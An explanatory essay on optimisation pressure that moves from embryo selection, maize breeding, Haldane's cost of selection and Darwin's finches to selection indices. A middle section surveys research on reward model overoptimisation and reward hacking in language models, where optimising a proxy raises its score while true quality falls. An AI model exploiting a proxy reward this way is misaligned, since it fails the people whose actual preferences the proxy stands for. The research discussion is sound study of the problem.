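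Choosing the best of 100 twice applies twice as many bits of selection as doing it once, so the factor of √k does not mean that each bit achieves more. The advantage of many rounds is that fewer candidates need to be examined, sometimes far fewer. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that picking the better chromosome from each available pair in both parents, using a genetic predictor that explains a third of the variation in a trait, would gain 2.1 standard deviations. Matching that gain by choosing among whole embryos would require about five million of them.

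### Embryo selection, once and repeatedly

Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already compared selecting human embryos for intelligence once with doing so repeatedly, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the expected IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. They simulated ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the work. Implanting the best of ten embryos gained an average of 11.5 points over picking one at random.

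Each additional embryo would help less. On the same assumptions, the best of 100 would gain about 19 points and the best of 1,000 about 24. Branwen explains that after ten embryos the next has a 1-in-10 chance of being the best so far, and after 1,000 only a 1-in-1,000 chance. The improvements also get smaller.

Later estimates for a single round are lower. Branwen put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at nine points using common genetic variants and about three points using the best predictor available in 2016. After allowing for embryos that do not survive storage or fail to implant, Branwen expected well under one point. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a within-family heritability estimate of only 0.14, which implies a gain of about six points from ten embryos even with a perfect genetic predictor.

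Shulman and Bostrom thought selection would become vastly more effective if several generations could fit into less time than a person takes to grow up. They described a procedure for doing this, called iterated embryo selection.

1. Read the genes of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
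4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

If every round delivered the full 11.5 points, three rounds of choosing the best of ten would gain about 35 points, compared with 24 for one round of choosing the best of 1,000. The 35 is simply Shulman and Bostrom's figure for one round multiplied by three, and the gain per round would shrink as variation ran out. Branwen thinks about a dozen generations could raise a trait by many standard deviations, but is unsure what such an extreme change would do to a person. The procedure would also be limited to genetic variants the original donors carried. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells.

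### A century of maize

The Illinois maize experiment provides evidence from real selection. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), a short notice from the experiment's early years, gives a starting protein content of 10.9%. After about 17 years of selection, the high-protein strain had 14.83% and the low-protein strain 7.71%.

The high strain reached 32% by the hundredth generation. Its gains barely slowed, from about 0.23 percentage points a year in the first 17 years to 0.21 a year after that. If the original ears had a standard deviation of one percentage point, as in the illustrative field, the strain moved by 21 standard deviations. An ear that extreme would occur about once in 10<sup>97</sup> ears, so the original field contained nothing like it for a single filter to select.

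No single year required severe selection either. With a heritability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of one point, a breeder could gain 0.21 points by discarding only the worst quarter of the ears. The maize is a good example of how Wright's slight but continuing pressure can have a large cumulative effect.

The response lasted partly because so many genes affect these traits. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil strains at generation 70. At least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference between the strains, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. If only a few genes had mattered, selection would soon have made the best version of each universal, and progress would have stopped.

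According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, the breeders brought in no outside seed in more than 100 cycles. At generation 48, they reversed the direction of selection in some of the low-oil and low-protein plants, and oil and protein quickly rose again, so plenty of genetic variation remained after half a century of selection. The low-oil strain eventually stopped responding because its oil content was too close to zero to measure further reductions, not because it had run out of variation.

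Mutation can also replace some of the variation that selection uses up. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection for flowering* cites an experiment in which researchers selected flour beetles for pupa weight over 130 generations. Pupa weight kept increasing while genetic variance declined only slightly, and new mutations seemed the best explanation.

### What limits accumulation?

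TsviBT uses coin flips to show how far selection can raise a score before variation runs out. The score is the number of heads minus the number of tails in 1,024 fair flips. Its standard deviation is 32, so the maximum of 1,024 is 32 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million random sets of flips typically scores less than five standard deviations above the mean. Repeated selection can get much closer to the maximum by keeping the heads and reflipping the tails.

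There is less room above the mean if most of the coins already land heads. With 10,000 fair coins, the maximum is 100 standard deviations above the mean, but if each coin has a 99% chance of heads, the maximum is only about ten above. The same is true of a population in which most of the favourable genes are already common.

Severe selection can also waste variation. A breeder who plants only the best ear each year gets a large immediate gain but loses useful genes that other ears carried. Shulman and Bostrom note that iterated embryo selection would need many donors to avoid harm from inbreeding, or would have to use much of its selective power to remove harmful recessive genes.

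Random noise is another limit, and *Selection As Noisy Channel* analyses it by treating selection as the transmission of a message from the environment to a population. The noise has three sources. Rich soil makes a plant look genetically better than it is, so the breeder misreads the message. Genetic drift, the chance variation in which genes a finite population passes on, corrupts the message in transmission. Mutation adds random changes to the genes. Without mutation, all variation would eventually disappear, but most mutations are harmful, so much of what selection achieves is removing them.

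Repetition helps selection overcome drift, the change in a gene's frequency due to chance. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 carries a version of a gene with a 1% advantage, and that each individual has one copy. Selection raises the share of carriers by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation, while chance typically moves it 1.6 points up or down, so the effect of selection is practically invisible in one generation. After 100 generations, selection has raised the share by about 23 points, and chance has typically moved it by no more than about 16.

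The usual rule is that selection prevails over drift when the population size multiplied by the selection coefficient is well above 1. In this example, that product is 10. *Selection As Noisy Channel* describes the rule as the point where signal and noise are equal, but here the noise in any one generation is about six times the signal. The rule still works because the effect of selection at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number.

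### Haldane's cost of selection

Selection also uses up some of a population's reproduction. J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of the mathematical theory of evolution, calculated how much in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957). *Selection As Noisy Channel* simplifies his calculation for a favourable version of a gene spreading through a population. Let p be the share of the population that carries it, and let s be its advantage, assumed to be small.

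1. In each generation the population falls short of its best possible reproduction by about s(1 − p), because a share 1 − p still lacks the better version.
2. Selection raises p by about s·p(1 − p) per generation.
3. Dividing the shortfall by the rise gives 1/p, the cost per unit increase in p. The advantage s cancels out.
4. Adding this up from the initial share p<sub>0</sub> to 1 gives a total cost of −ln p<sub>0</sub>.

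If one individual in 1,000 has the better version at the start, the lost reproduction adds up to 6.9 times the size of the population, which corresponds to 6.9 nats, or about ten bits. Stronger selection does not change this total, because a larger advantage increases the loss per generation but proportionately reduces the number of generations.

This is consistent with the maize table, where ten bits in several rounds achieved more than ten bits in one. The extra gain in the table comes from new combinations of many genes. Haldane's calculation follows only one gene, so no new combinations can arise.

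Haldane saw an advantage in spreading selection out over time. Peppered moths had undergone strong selection for colour, and he imagined equally intense selection on ten other independently inherited traits at once. Only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would probably have died out. It might well have survived if the ten episodes had come in different centuries, because its numbers could have recovered between them.

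Haldane's estimate of the actual speed of evolution is less secure. He assumed that replacing one version of a gene with another typically requires selective deaths totalling 30 times the population size, and guessed that selection seldom reduces reproduction by more than about 10%. That gave one replacement every 300 generations. Motoo Kimura relied on this limit in 1968 when he argued that most evolutionary change in molecules is neutral, meaning that selection did not cause it. But Haldane had no data to support the 10% figure, and he compared the population with an ideal individual that usually does not exist. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) found that the proportion of selective deaths in artificial plant populations was far higher than 10%.

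*Selection As Noisy Channel* also proposes a limit on how much information selection can transmit in a generation: about ½ ln(1 + N·V) nats, where N is the effective population size and V is the variance of the logarithm of fitness. For a population of 1,000 in which half have a 10% advantage, the formula gives about 0.6 nats per generation, so a change that requires 6.9 nats would need at least 12 generations. The limit is very loose in this case, because selection with a 10% advantage would in fact need about 145 generations to raise the share of carriers from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000. The formula also rests on rough approximations, and the underlying model excludes sexual reproduction, so it doesn't limit what the maize breeder can achieve.

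### Do many generations belong in the definition?

The maize partly supports the Arbital reader's guess. Repeated selection produced plants that no single filter could have found in the original field, and large effects of selection usually come from many rounds. But many rounds shouldn't be part of the definition. If they were, a breeder who selected for only one year would apply no optimisation pressure, even by keeping one ear in a million. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers from a language model wouldn't count either.

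Any minimum number of generations would also be arbitrary, since the table shows a clear gain from just two. We can't infer much from the number alone, because a hundred rounds of filtering identical copies would change nothing.

It is better to measure pressure by the selection differential of a single round, and to state separately how many rounds there were and what renewed the variation between them. The total pressure is then the sum of the differentials. In the illustrative field, ten bits of selection give a total of 3.37 standard deviations if applied in one round and 5.27 if divided among three. Multiplying the total by the heritability gives the total response, as long as the heritability and the spread stay the same. Rounds that favour less protein count as negative, so a breeder who reverses direction every year can select severely for a century and still have a total near zero.

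## Does the pressure need a steady direction or a narrow target?

The total pressure over many rounds depends on how consistently the rounds push in the same direction. Suppose a filter has a selection differential of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 100 rounds. If every round favours more of the trait, the total is 10 standard deviations. If a coin toss decides whether each round favours more or less, most of the selection cancels out and the total is typically about 1, in either direction. This is because a sum of random steps grows only with the square root of their number, as in genetic drift.

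A slight bias is enough to matter in the long run. Suppose 60% of the rounds, at random, favour more of the trait. After 100 rounds the expected total is 2 standard deviations, which is hard to tell apart from the total of 1 that coin tosses typically produce. After 10,000 rounds it is 200, compared with about 10 for coin tosses. Changes also cancel less if the direction rarely reverses. If the breeder tosses the coin only once every ten rounds, the typical total after 100 rounds is 3.2 instead of 1.

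### How steady is natural selection?

The best-known field evidence comes from Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. Peter and Rosemary Grant, biologists at Princeton University, and their students tracked every finch there from birth to death, according to a news report in Science (2002). *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2002) reports that the medium ground finch and the cactus finch both changed several times in body size and in two beak traits between 1972 and 2001. Selection was frequent, but it kept one direction in some periods and oscillated in others.

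Grant and Grant concluded that evolution is predictable in the short term from selection and inheritance, the two quantities in the breeder's equation. Over decades it is unpredictable, because the direction of selection depends on the environment, which fluctuates. Nobody could have predicted in 1972 what either species would look like in 2001. Besides selection, occasional interbreeding between the species made the cactus finches more varied and altered the shape of their beaks.

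One later reversal had a clear cause: competition for food with a larger species. According to Grant (2006), the large ground finch had been multiplying on the island and reached about 354 birds in 2003. It ate the fruits of a plant called Tribulus, and a shortage of these fruits was predicted to favour smaller beaks in the medium ground finch. Only 16 mm of rain fell in 2003 and 25 mm in 2004. Neither species bred in those years, both declined drastically, and from 2004 to 2005 medium ground finches with large beaks fared much worse than the rest.

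It is less clear how typical the finches are. Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009), in *It's about time*, reviewed studies that had measured selection repeatedly in wild populations. They found that its strength often varied considerably from year to year and its direction changed frequently. They also warned that sampling error might exaggerate the variation. Morrissey and Hadfield (2012), in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, reanalysed the same data with methods that allow for this error, and concluded that directional selection is "remarkably constant over time" in size and direction.

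Sampling error alone can make selection appear to reverse direction. Suppose the true selection gradient is 0.1 every year, but each year's sample is small enough to give the estimate a standard error of 0.15. About a quarter of the estimates will then be negative, and the estimate will change sign from one year to the next about 38% of the time.

Morrissey and Hadfield's result does not refute the Grants. Selection that is usually steady can still reverse when a drought and a new competitor arrive together, and a review of many populations will contain few such events. Caruso, Morrissey and colleagues (2017) found that selection varied more among experimental treatments than among years or places in field observations. This suggests that the environment does influence selection, even if ordinary differences between years are often too small to reveal it.

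The dispute matters to anyone who cites evolution as an example of heavy optimisation, because the total amount of optimisation depends on which side is right. It doesn't affect the definition of pressure. Biologists on both sides measured selection one year at a time, and selection still occurred in years when its direction reversed. Whether the direction is steady is better treated as a separate fact about a series of rounds, like the number of rounds.

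### A direction and a target

The Arbital reader wondered whether "the same narrow target" would be more accurate than "the same direction". These phrases describe different filters. Directional selection favours more of a trait, or less of it, without a stopping point, while stabilising selection favours an intermediate value and removes both extremes.

The difference is easiest to see when both filters are equally severe. In the illustrative maize field, mean protein is 10%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point and a heritability of 0.5. One breeder keeps the 1 in 1,024 ears with the highest protein, and another keeps the 1 in 1,024 closest to the mean, so both apply ten bits of selection.

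| | Top 1 in 1,024 | Middle 1 in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein in the selected ears | above 13.10% | 9.999% to 10.001% |
| Mean of the selected ears | 13.37% | 10.00% |
| Standard deviation of the selected ears, in percentage points | 0.26 | 0.0007 |
| Mean of the next crop | 11.69% | 10.00% |
| Standard deviation of the next crop, in percentage points | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The first breeder moves the mean of the selected ears by about 3.4 standard deviations. The second leaves the mean unchanged but removes nearly all the variation among the selected ears.

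The last row assumes that very many genes each affect the trait slightly, and that unrelated plants mate at random. Under those assumptions, most of the variation returns in one generation. Ears with exactly 10% protein differ genetically, because some had good genes and poor soil and others had the reverse. Sexual reproduction makes those differences show up again in the protein content of the next generation.

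The second breeder's selection differential is zero, no matter how severe the filter is. The differential measures only the pressure on the mean, so filters of this kind need a second measure, such as the fall in variance among the selected candidates. Pressure on the mean returns when something shifts the field's mean away from 10%. If stray pollen raises the mean to 10.5% and the breeder keeps the tenth of the ears closest to 10%, those ears average about 10%. The differential is then about −0.5 percentage points, and the next crop's mean moves halfway back to 10%.

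The same rule can be directional at one time and stabilising at another. If a breeder always keeps the tenth of the ears closest to 15% protein, the field's average at first rises by about 0.88 points a year, as it would under directional selection, and reaches 15% after about six years. After that, the breeder still discards nine ears in ten, but the average does not move. If a bad batch of seed takes the average above 15%, the breeder will select for less protein.

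If a wild population strays above and below a fixed optimum, the direction of selection will keep reversing even though the target never moves. We therefore can't tell from a count of reversals whether the target is fixed or moving.

The word "narrow" is also ambiguous, and neither meaning gives a good reason to put a narrow target into the definition. If it means a short range on the scale of the trait, directional selection has no narrow target, because the range above 13.10% has no upper end. The definition would then imply that the Illinois breeders who selected for high protein for a century applied no optimisation pressure. If it means a small share of the candidates, the top 1 in 1,024 is just as narrow as the middle 1 in 1,024, and "narrow" adds nothing to "strong".

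### Small targets and broad basins

Writers on AI usually use "target" to mean a small share of the possibilities. LessWrong's page *Optimization* describes an optimisation process as one that searches a large space and hits small, improbable targets. Yudkowsky's optimisation power is based on the same idea. Such a target does not have to lie in any particular direction.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimising system by its robustness. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way.

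Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the square root of two, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Similarly, if someone removes a wall at night from a house under construction, the builders replace it in the morning. But a satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge, so Flint doesn't count it as an optimising system.

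Flint describes such systems by three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far the part that optimises can be separated from the part that changes. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. A robot carrying a vase is easy to retarget by changing a few numbers in its memory, while a ball rolling into a valley is not easy to retarget.

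The two definitions differ on some simple cases. A breeder who picks the best of 1,024 ears achieves ten bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure. But if someone swaps that ear for another on the way to the field, nothing corrects the mistake, so a single round of selection has little of the robustness Flint requires. Yudkowsky's measure also gives a ball at the bottom of a valley the same score whether it rolled there unaided or with a robot's help. Flint considers the system with the robot a much stronger optimiser, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

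Repeated breeding fits both definitions. A breeder who keeps the ears closest to 15% protein will bring fields to 15% from many different starting points, and will bring them back after an accident. The system is also easy to retarget. When the Illinois breeders reversed selection in some of their plants, the protein content changed direction too.

Flint's definition requires a steady target but not a steady direction. The square-root program, for example, raises a guess that is too low and lowers one that is too high. The definition also explains what a stabilising filter does once the mean has stopped moving. The filter keeps the trait in place against disturbances. But the definition can't replace the selection differential as a measure of how strong a pressure is. A system may withstand a large disturbance of one kind and fail after a small one of another, and Flint's essay gives no rule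 for combining these into a single scale of strength.

### When the filter uses a proxy

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. A filter that uses a proxy can keep a steady direction on its own scale while what people want stops improving or gets worse.

Breeders want good genes but measure protein, which is a proxy. Imperfect heritability reduces their gain, but the crop still improves, and stricter selection improves it further.

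Developers of language models often use a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when they optimise for this kind of proxy for human preference. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

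They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series for each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and let α and β be constants that depend on the proxy. Then

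gold score with best-of-n = d(α − βd),

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α represents the early gain and β the later loss. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

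Larger proxies and more training data improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A model can also change a great deal without affecting either score, for example if a developer trains it to use British spelling. Despite this warning, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still use "optimization pressure" for what a limit on the KL divergence restricts.

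Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because they were better in its training data. Selecting for a high score then produces longer and longer answers, well past the length at which they stop being useful. Ordinary noise is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise and both follow bell curves, selection is divided between the two in proportion to their variances, as in the breeder's field, and the gold score always rises with the proxy score.

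The gold model is only an imitation of human judgement, so the experiments leave out the gap between what judges choose and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Later results on proxies

The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

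Aouad and colleagues examined how much the data behind the proxy limits the gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL divergence in nats and M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model the gain grows roughly in proportion to

σ√min(log M, K).

When data is plentiful, K limits the gain to at most σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 samples, K is 5.9, so the ceiling is 3.4 standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling, since the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.2. When data is scarce, more pressure doesn't raise the ceiling in this model, and more data raises it only a little. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

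They tested how the highest gold reward depends on data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For every proxy they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained only 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%. This comparison therefore shows that the returns to data diminish steeply, but it doesn't establish the exact formula. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

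Selecting harder on an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is weaker than the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey that relies on the paper and describes a rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. The 2025 paper also uses the word "inevitable". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which the true reward does not fall. If a proxy overstates the true reward of every answer by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, and selecting harder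 does no harm.

Even the claim that the average true reward changes direction at most once needs another condition. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score puts it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 in 10,000, and bad otherwise. A random answer is good 40% of the time and the best of three 60% of the time. The best of 100 is good only 1% of the time, but the best of 100,000 is almost always good. The average true reward therefore rises, falls and rises again as the number of samples grows. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. This also affects their practical method, since they search for the safest number of samples assuming there is only one turning point.

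The kind of error found among the highest scores matters most. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary outputs that each appear 49% of the time, and one is better than the other. The third appears 2% of the time and gets the highest proxy score, mainly because of a feature unrelated to quality. In a typical sample, the proxy looks informative. Best-of-n selects the better ordinary output 49% of the time at n = 1 and 88% at n = 5, but only 13% at n = 100, because 87% of samples that large include the rare output.

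*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the matter more generally. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper considers keeping only the top share of candidates by proxy score and shrinking that share towards zero, which is the same as adding bits of selection. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected candidates falls to zero, and further selection is useless. If extreme errors are more common still, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that when extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare, the result is the same whether or not the two are independent.

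The most pessimistic result, from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), concerns the limit of very strong optimisation. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever maximises a fixed proxy for its designer's preferences over outcomes. They compare it with an agent that acts without any information, such as a robot that is controlled by an untrained network and just falls over. Under their conditions, the capable agent does much worse than the ignorant one unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. An agent of limited capability can do better than both.

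Marklund and colleagues prove this for conditions in which nearly all outcomes are close to worthless to the designer, and it is debatable whether the real world meets them. Their theorem is about a perfect maximiser, so developers can't use it to work out how much pressure is safe in practice. But it gives a reason to doubt that a steady target is always desirable.

Gao and colleagues reached a related conclusion from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer stops at regular intervals, collects fresh human judgements and trains a new proxy. If α and β stay the same at each stage and the distances add up to d, dividing a run into k stages raises the final gold score by βd log k. The score rises because the pressure changes direction slightly at every stage. The formula must fail at some point, since it implies that adding more stages would raise the score without limit.

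### Errors that persist from round to round

Repeated measurement can correct mistakes caused by noise, such as a patch of rich soil, but only if the errors in each round are independent of those in earlier rounds.

In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) studied a simple model of competition in which performance in each period is skill plus noise. They showed that the survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall. It falls only if the noise in one period depends on the noise in the period before.

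In the maize field, a breeder has 1,000 types of plant that make exact copies of themselves, and their genetic quality follows a bell curve. Ten types, chosen at random, grow every year in a corner with soil so rich that they outscore all the others. Each year the breeder discards the lower-scoring half of the types. After four years the survivors' genes are about 1.7 standard deviations better than average. After six years the figure is 1.0, because most of the remaining types come from the rich corner. After seven years only those types remain, and their genes are about average.

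The breeder selected in the same direction every year and applied seven bits of selection in total. Repeated selection with the same filter accumulates the filter's consistent errors along with everything else it selects for. Moving the plants to new plots each year would have prevented the failure, as switching to a new proxy does for a reward model.

### Must every part serve one trait?

The Arbital reader's other suggestion was that every element of an optimised agent serves a single trait, which had no strong competitor.

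When several traits affect what the filter keeps, the selection differential already accounts for the competition between them. If r is the correlation between the filter's score and a trait, the differential for that trait is r times what it would be if the score measured only that trait. Suppose protein accounts for half the variance in the score the breeder uses to choose ears, and unrelated influences such as disease account for the other half. Then r is 0.71, and keeping the top tenth gives a differential of 1.24 standard deviations instead of 1.76. The other influences weaken the pressure on protein but don't eliminate it, so the definition doesn't need to exclude them.

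The requirement that every element serve the trait is harder to meet, and even natural selection, the usual example of a powerful optimiser, does not meet it. In a population of 1,000, a gene that changes an organism's reproductive success by one part in 100,000 spreads or disappears almost entirely by chance, so selection can't in practice make it serve anything. If Kimura was right that most molecular change in evolution is neutral, this is true of a large part of what has evolved. Flint's definition doesn't require every part to work only towards the target either. Under Flint's definition, a team of builders is an optimising system even though its members also eat, sleep and think about other things.

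A filter removes features that lower the score enough to affect which candidates survive. Features that lower it only slightly can remain indefinitely, even if they don't serve the selected trait. Optimisation pressure can therefore produce an agent devoted in every part to one end, but anyone who infers such an agent from the pressure has to show that traits that don't serve that end would have lowered the score enough to be removed.

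## Does "general" mean selection along many axes?

Selection can be strong and consistent but act on only a few traits. On one reading, from the comment on Arbital's page, "strong, general optimization pressures" select strongly for many traits at once. Breeders have long wanted to do this too, but have found that selecting for more traits weakens selection for each one.

Haldane's 1957 paper on the cost of selection opens with the problem of breeding cattle for several qualities at once. Perhaps only one cow in a hundred has all the qualities a breeder wants, but cattle reproduce so slowly that culling even half the cows would shrink the herd. Picking out one cow in a hundred takes 6.6 bits of selection, and culling fewer than half the cows provides less than one bit.

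Haldane wanted to quantify a claim he considered fairly obvious, that natural selection can't be very intense for several traits at once "unless they happen to be controlled by the same genes". The exception is important because how hard it is to select for many traits at once depends mainly on how those traits are related.

### The cost of finding everything in one candidate

In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth (2021) makes a similar argument about recruiting people for very hard problems. Requiring above-median skill in mathematics takes one bit of selection, and requiring above-median writing as well takes about two. Each further skill adds another bit, so the number of people to test grows exponentially with the number of skills. Testing all of the world's roughly ten billion people would provide only about 34 bits, and finding a one-in-a-million expert in a single field takes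 20 of them.

Wentworth contrasts this with training. The time needed to teach someone several independent skills is the sum of the times for each, so it grows only linearly with the number of skills, provided that anyone knows how to teach them. He suspects that institutions train so little because training requires a test of whether it is working, and anyone with such a test can use it to select people instead. A commenter suggested selecting for one quality that is hard to teach and training the rest.

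Wentworth acknowledges that skills are correlated, but thinks the correlation could prevent exponential growth only if it increased rapidly as skills were added. In fact, a constant correlation can be enough. Suppose each skill is the sum of a talent common to all skills and a talent specific to that skill, and that both vary equally. Any two skills then have a correlation of 0.5, however many there are. If the talents follow bell curves, a person is above the median in all k skills exactly when the common talent, with its sign reversed, is smaller than each of the k specific talents. Each of these k + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in k + 1.

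If every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 is above the median in all ten skills, compared with one in 1,024 if the skills are independent. For 34 skills, it is one in 35 instead of one in 17 billion. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, it is about one in 150 for ten skills. Finding someone in the top 1 in 32 on each of ten skills takes 50 bits if the skills are independent, which is beyond Wentworth's cap, but only about 13 if the correlation is 0.5.

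Wentworth's ceiling still holds in another respect, because a recruiter can't hire anyone better than the best person alive. Breeders can get past this limit, since they don't need to find all the desired qualities in one existing plant. Suppose a maize breeder wants 100 parents and selects for ten independent traits, each with a heritability of 0.5. To find 100 ears in the better half on every trait in one round, the breeder would have to measure about 102,400. Selecting the better half on a different trait in each of ten rounds, with sexual reproduction between rounds, takes only 2,000 ears. Either way, the mean of each trait rises by about 0.40 standard deviations. In the ten-round method, the work for each further trait is added to the total, as it is in Wentworth's account of training.

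### Ten bits and ten traits

A breeder with only one round of selection must decide how to divide that selection among the traits. Suppose the ten traits are independent and follow bell curves, and the breeder can keep one ear in 1,024, which is ten bits of selection. The table compares three rules for choosing which ears to keep.

| Rule for keeping 1 in 1,024 | Selection differential for each trait, in standard deviations | Total over the ten traits |
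|---|---|---|
| Better half on every trait | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Highest sum of all ten traits | 1.07 | 10.7 |
| Highest on one trait | 3.37 for that trait, 0 for the other nine | 3.4 |

The figure for the sum follows from its standard deviation, which is √10, or about 3.16, times that of a single trait. The selected ears are 3.37 of these larger standard deviations above the mean, or 10.7 single-trait standard deviations. Each of the ten traits contributes a tenth of that.

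Selecting on the sum is better than setting ten separate standards because the breeder can keep an ear that is excellent on nine traits and slightly below average on the tenth. With separate standards, the breeder rejects this ear and keeps one that only just passes all ten.

Selecting on the sum produces a larger total than selecting on one trait, but if we treat the ten traits as perpendicular directions in space, both rules move the mean of the selected ears the same distance, 3.37 standard deviations. Selecting on the sum moves each trait by 1.07 standard deviations, and 1.07 × √10 is 3.37. No rule that keeps one ear in 1,024 can move the mean further in any direction. Adding traits to an equally weighted sum therefore spreads a fixed amount of pressure over more traits, and the shift in each trait falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of traits.

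Keeping the pressure on each trait constant as the number of traits grows requires a stricter filter. To give every trait a differential of one standard deviation, the breeder needs about nine bits for ten independent traits and about 75 bits for 100. No breeder could find the one plant in 2<sup>75</sup> that 100 traits would require, so a single filter can't be both strong and general over a large number of independent traits.

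### Index selection

Breeders call a weighted sum of this kind a selection index. According to Lin (1978), the idea comes from a formula that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1936 for telling species apart. Smith adapted it the same year for choosing plants, and Hazel (1943) extended it to animals in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*.

An index starts from the breeder's idea of merit, H = Σ a<sub>j</sub>G<sub>j</sub>, where G<sub>j</sub> is an animal's genetic value for trait j and a<sub>j</sub> is the economic value of one unit of that trait. The breeder can't observe the genetic values, so the index is I = Σ b<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>, where P<sub>j</sub> is the measured value of trait j and the weights b<sub>j</sub> are chosen to predict H as well as possible. If the traits are independent, the best weight for each is its economic value multiplied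 by its heritability. A trait worth twice as much as another but only a quarter as heritable gets half the weight.

*The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection* (Hazel and Lush, 1943) compared an index with two older practices, tandem selection and independent culling. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait for some generations and then turns to another. In independent culling, the breeder sets a separate minimum for each trait. For independent traits of equal importance, the index gave the most genetic gain and tandem selection the least.

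Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, extended the comparison to traits of unequal importance. He measured a trait's importance by λ, the product of its economic value, its heritability and its standard deviation. If the selection intensity is i and the traits are independent, one generation of selection on a single trait gains iλ, while an index gains

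i√(λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + … + λ<sub>n</sub>²).

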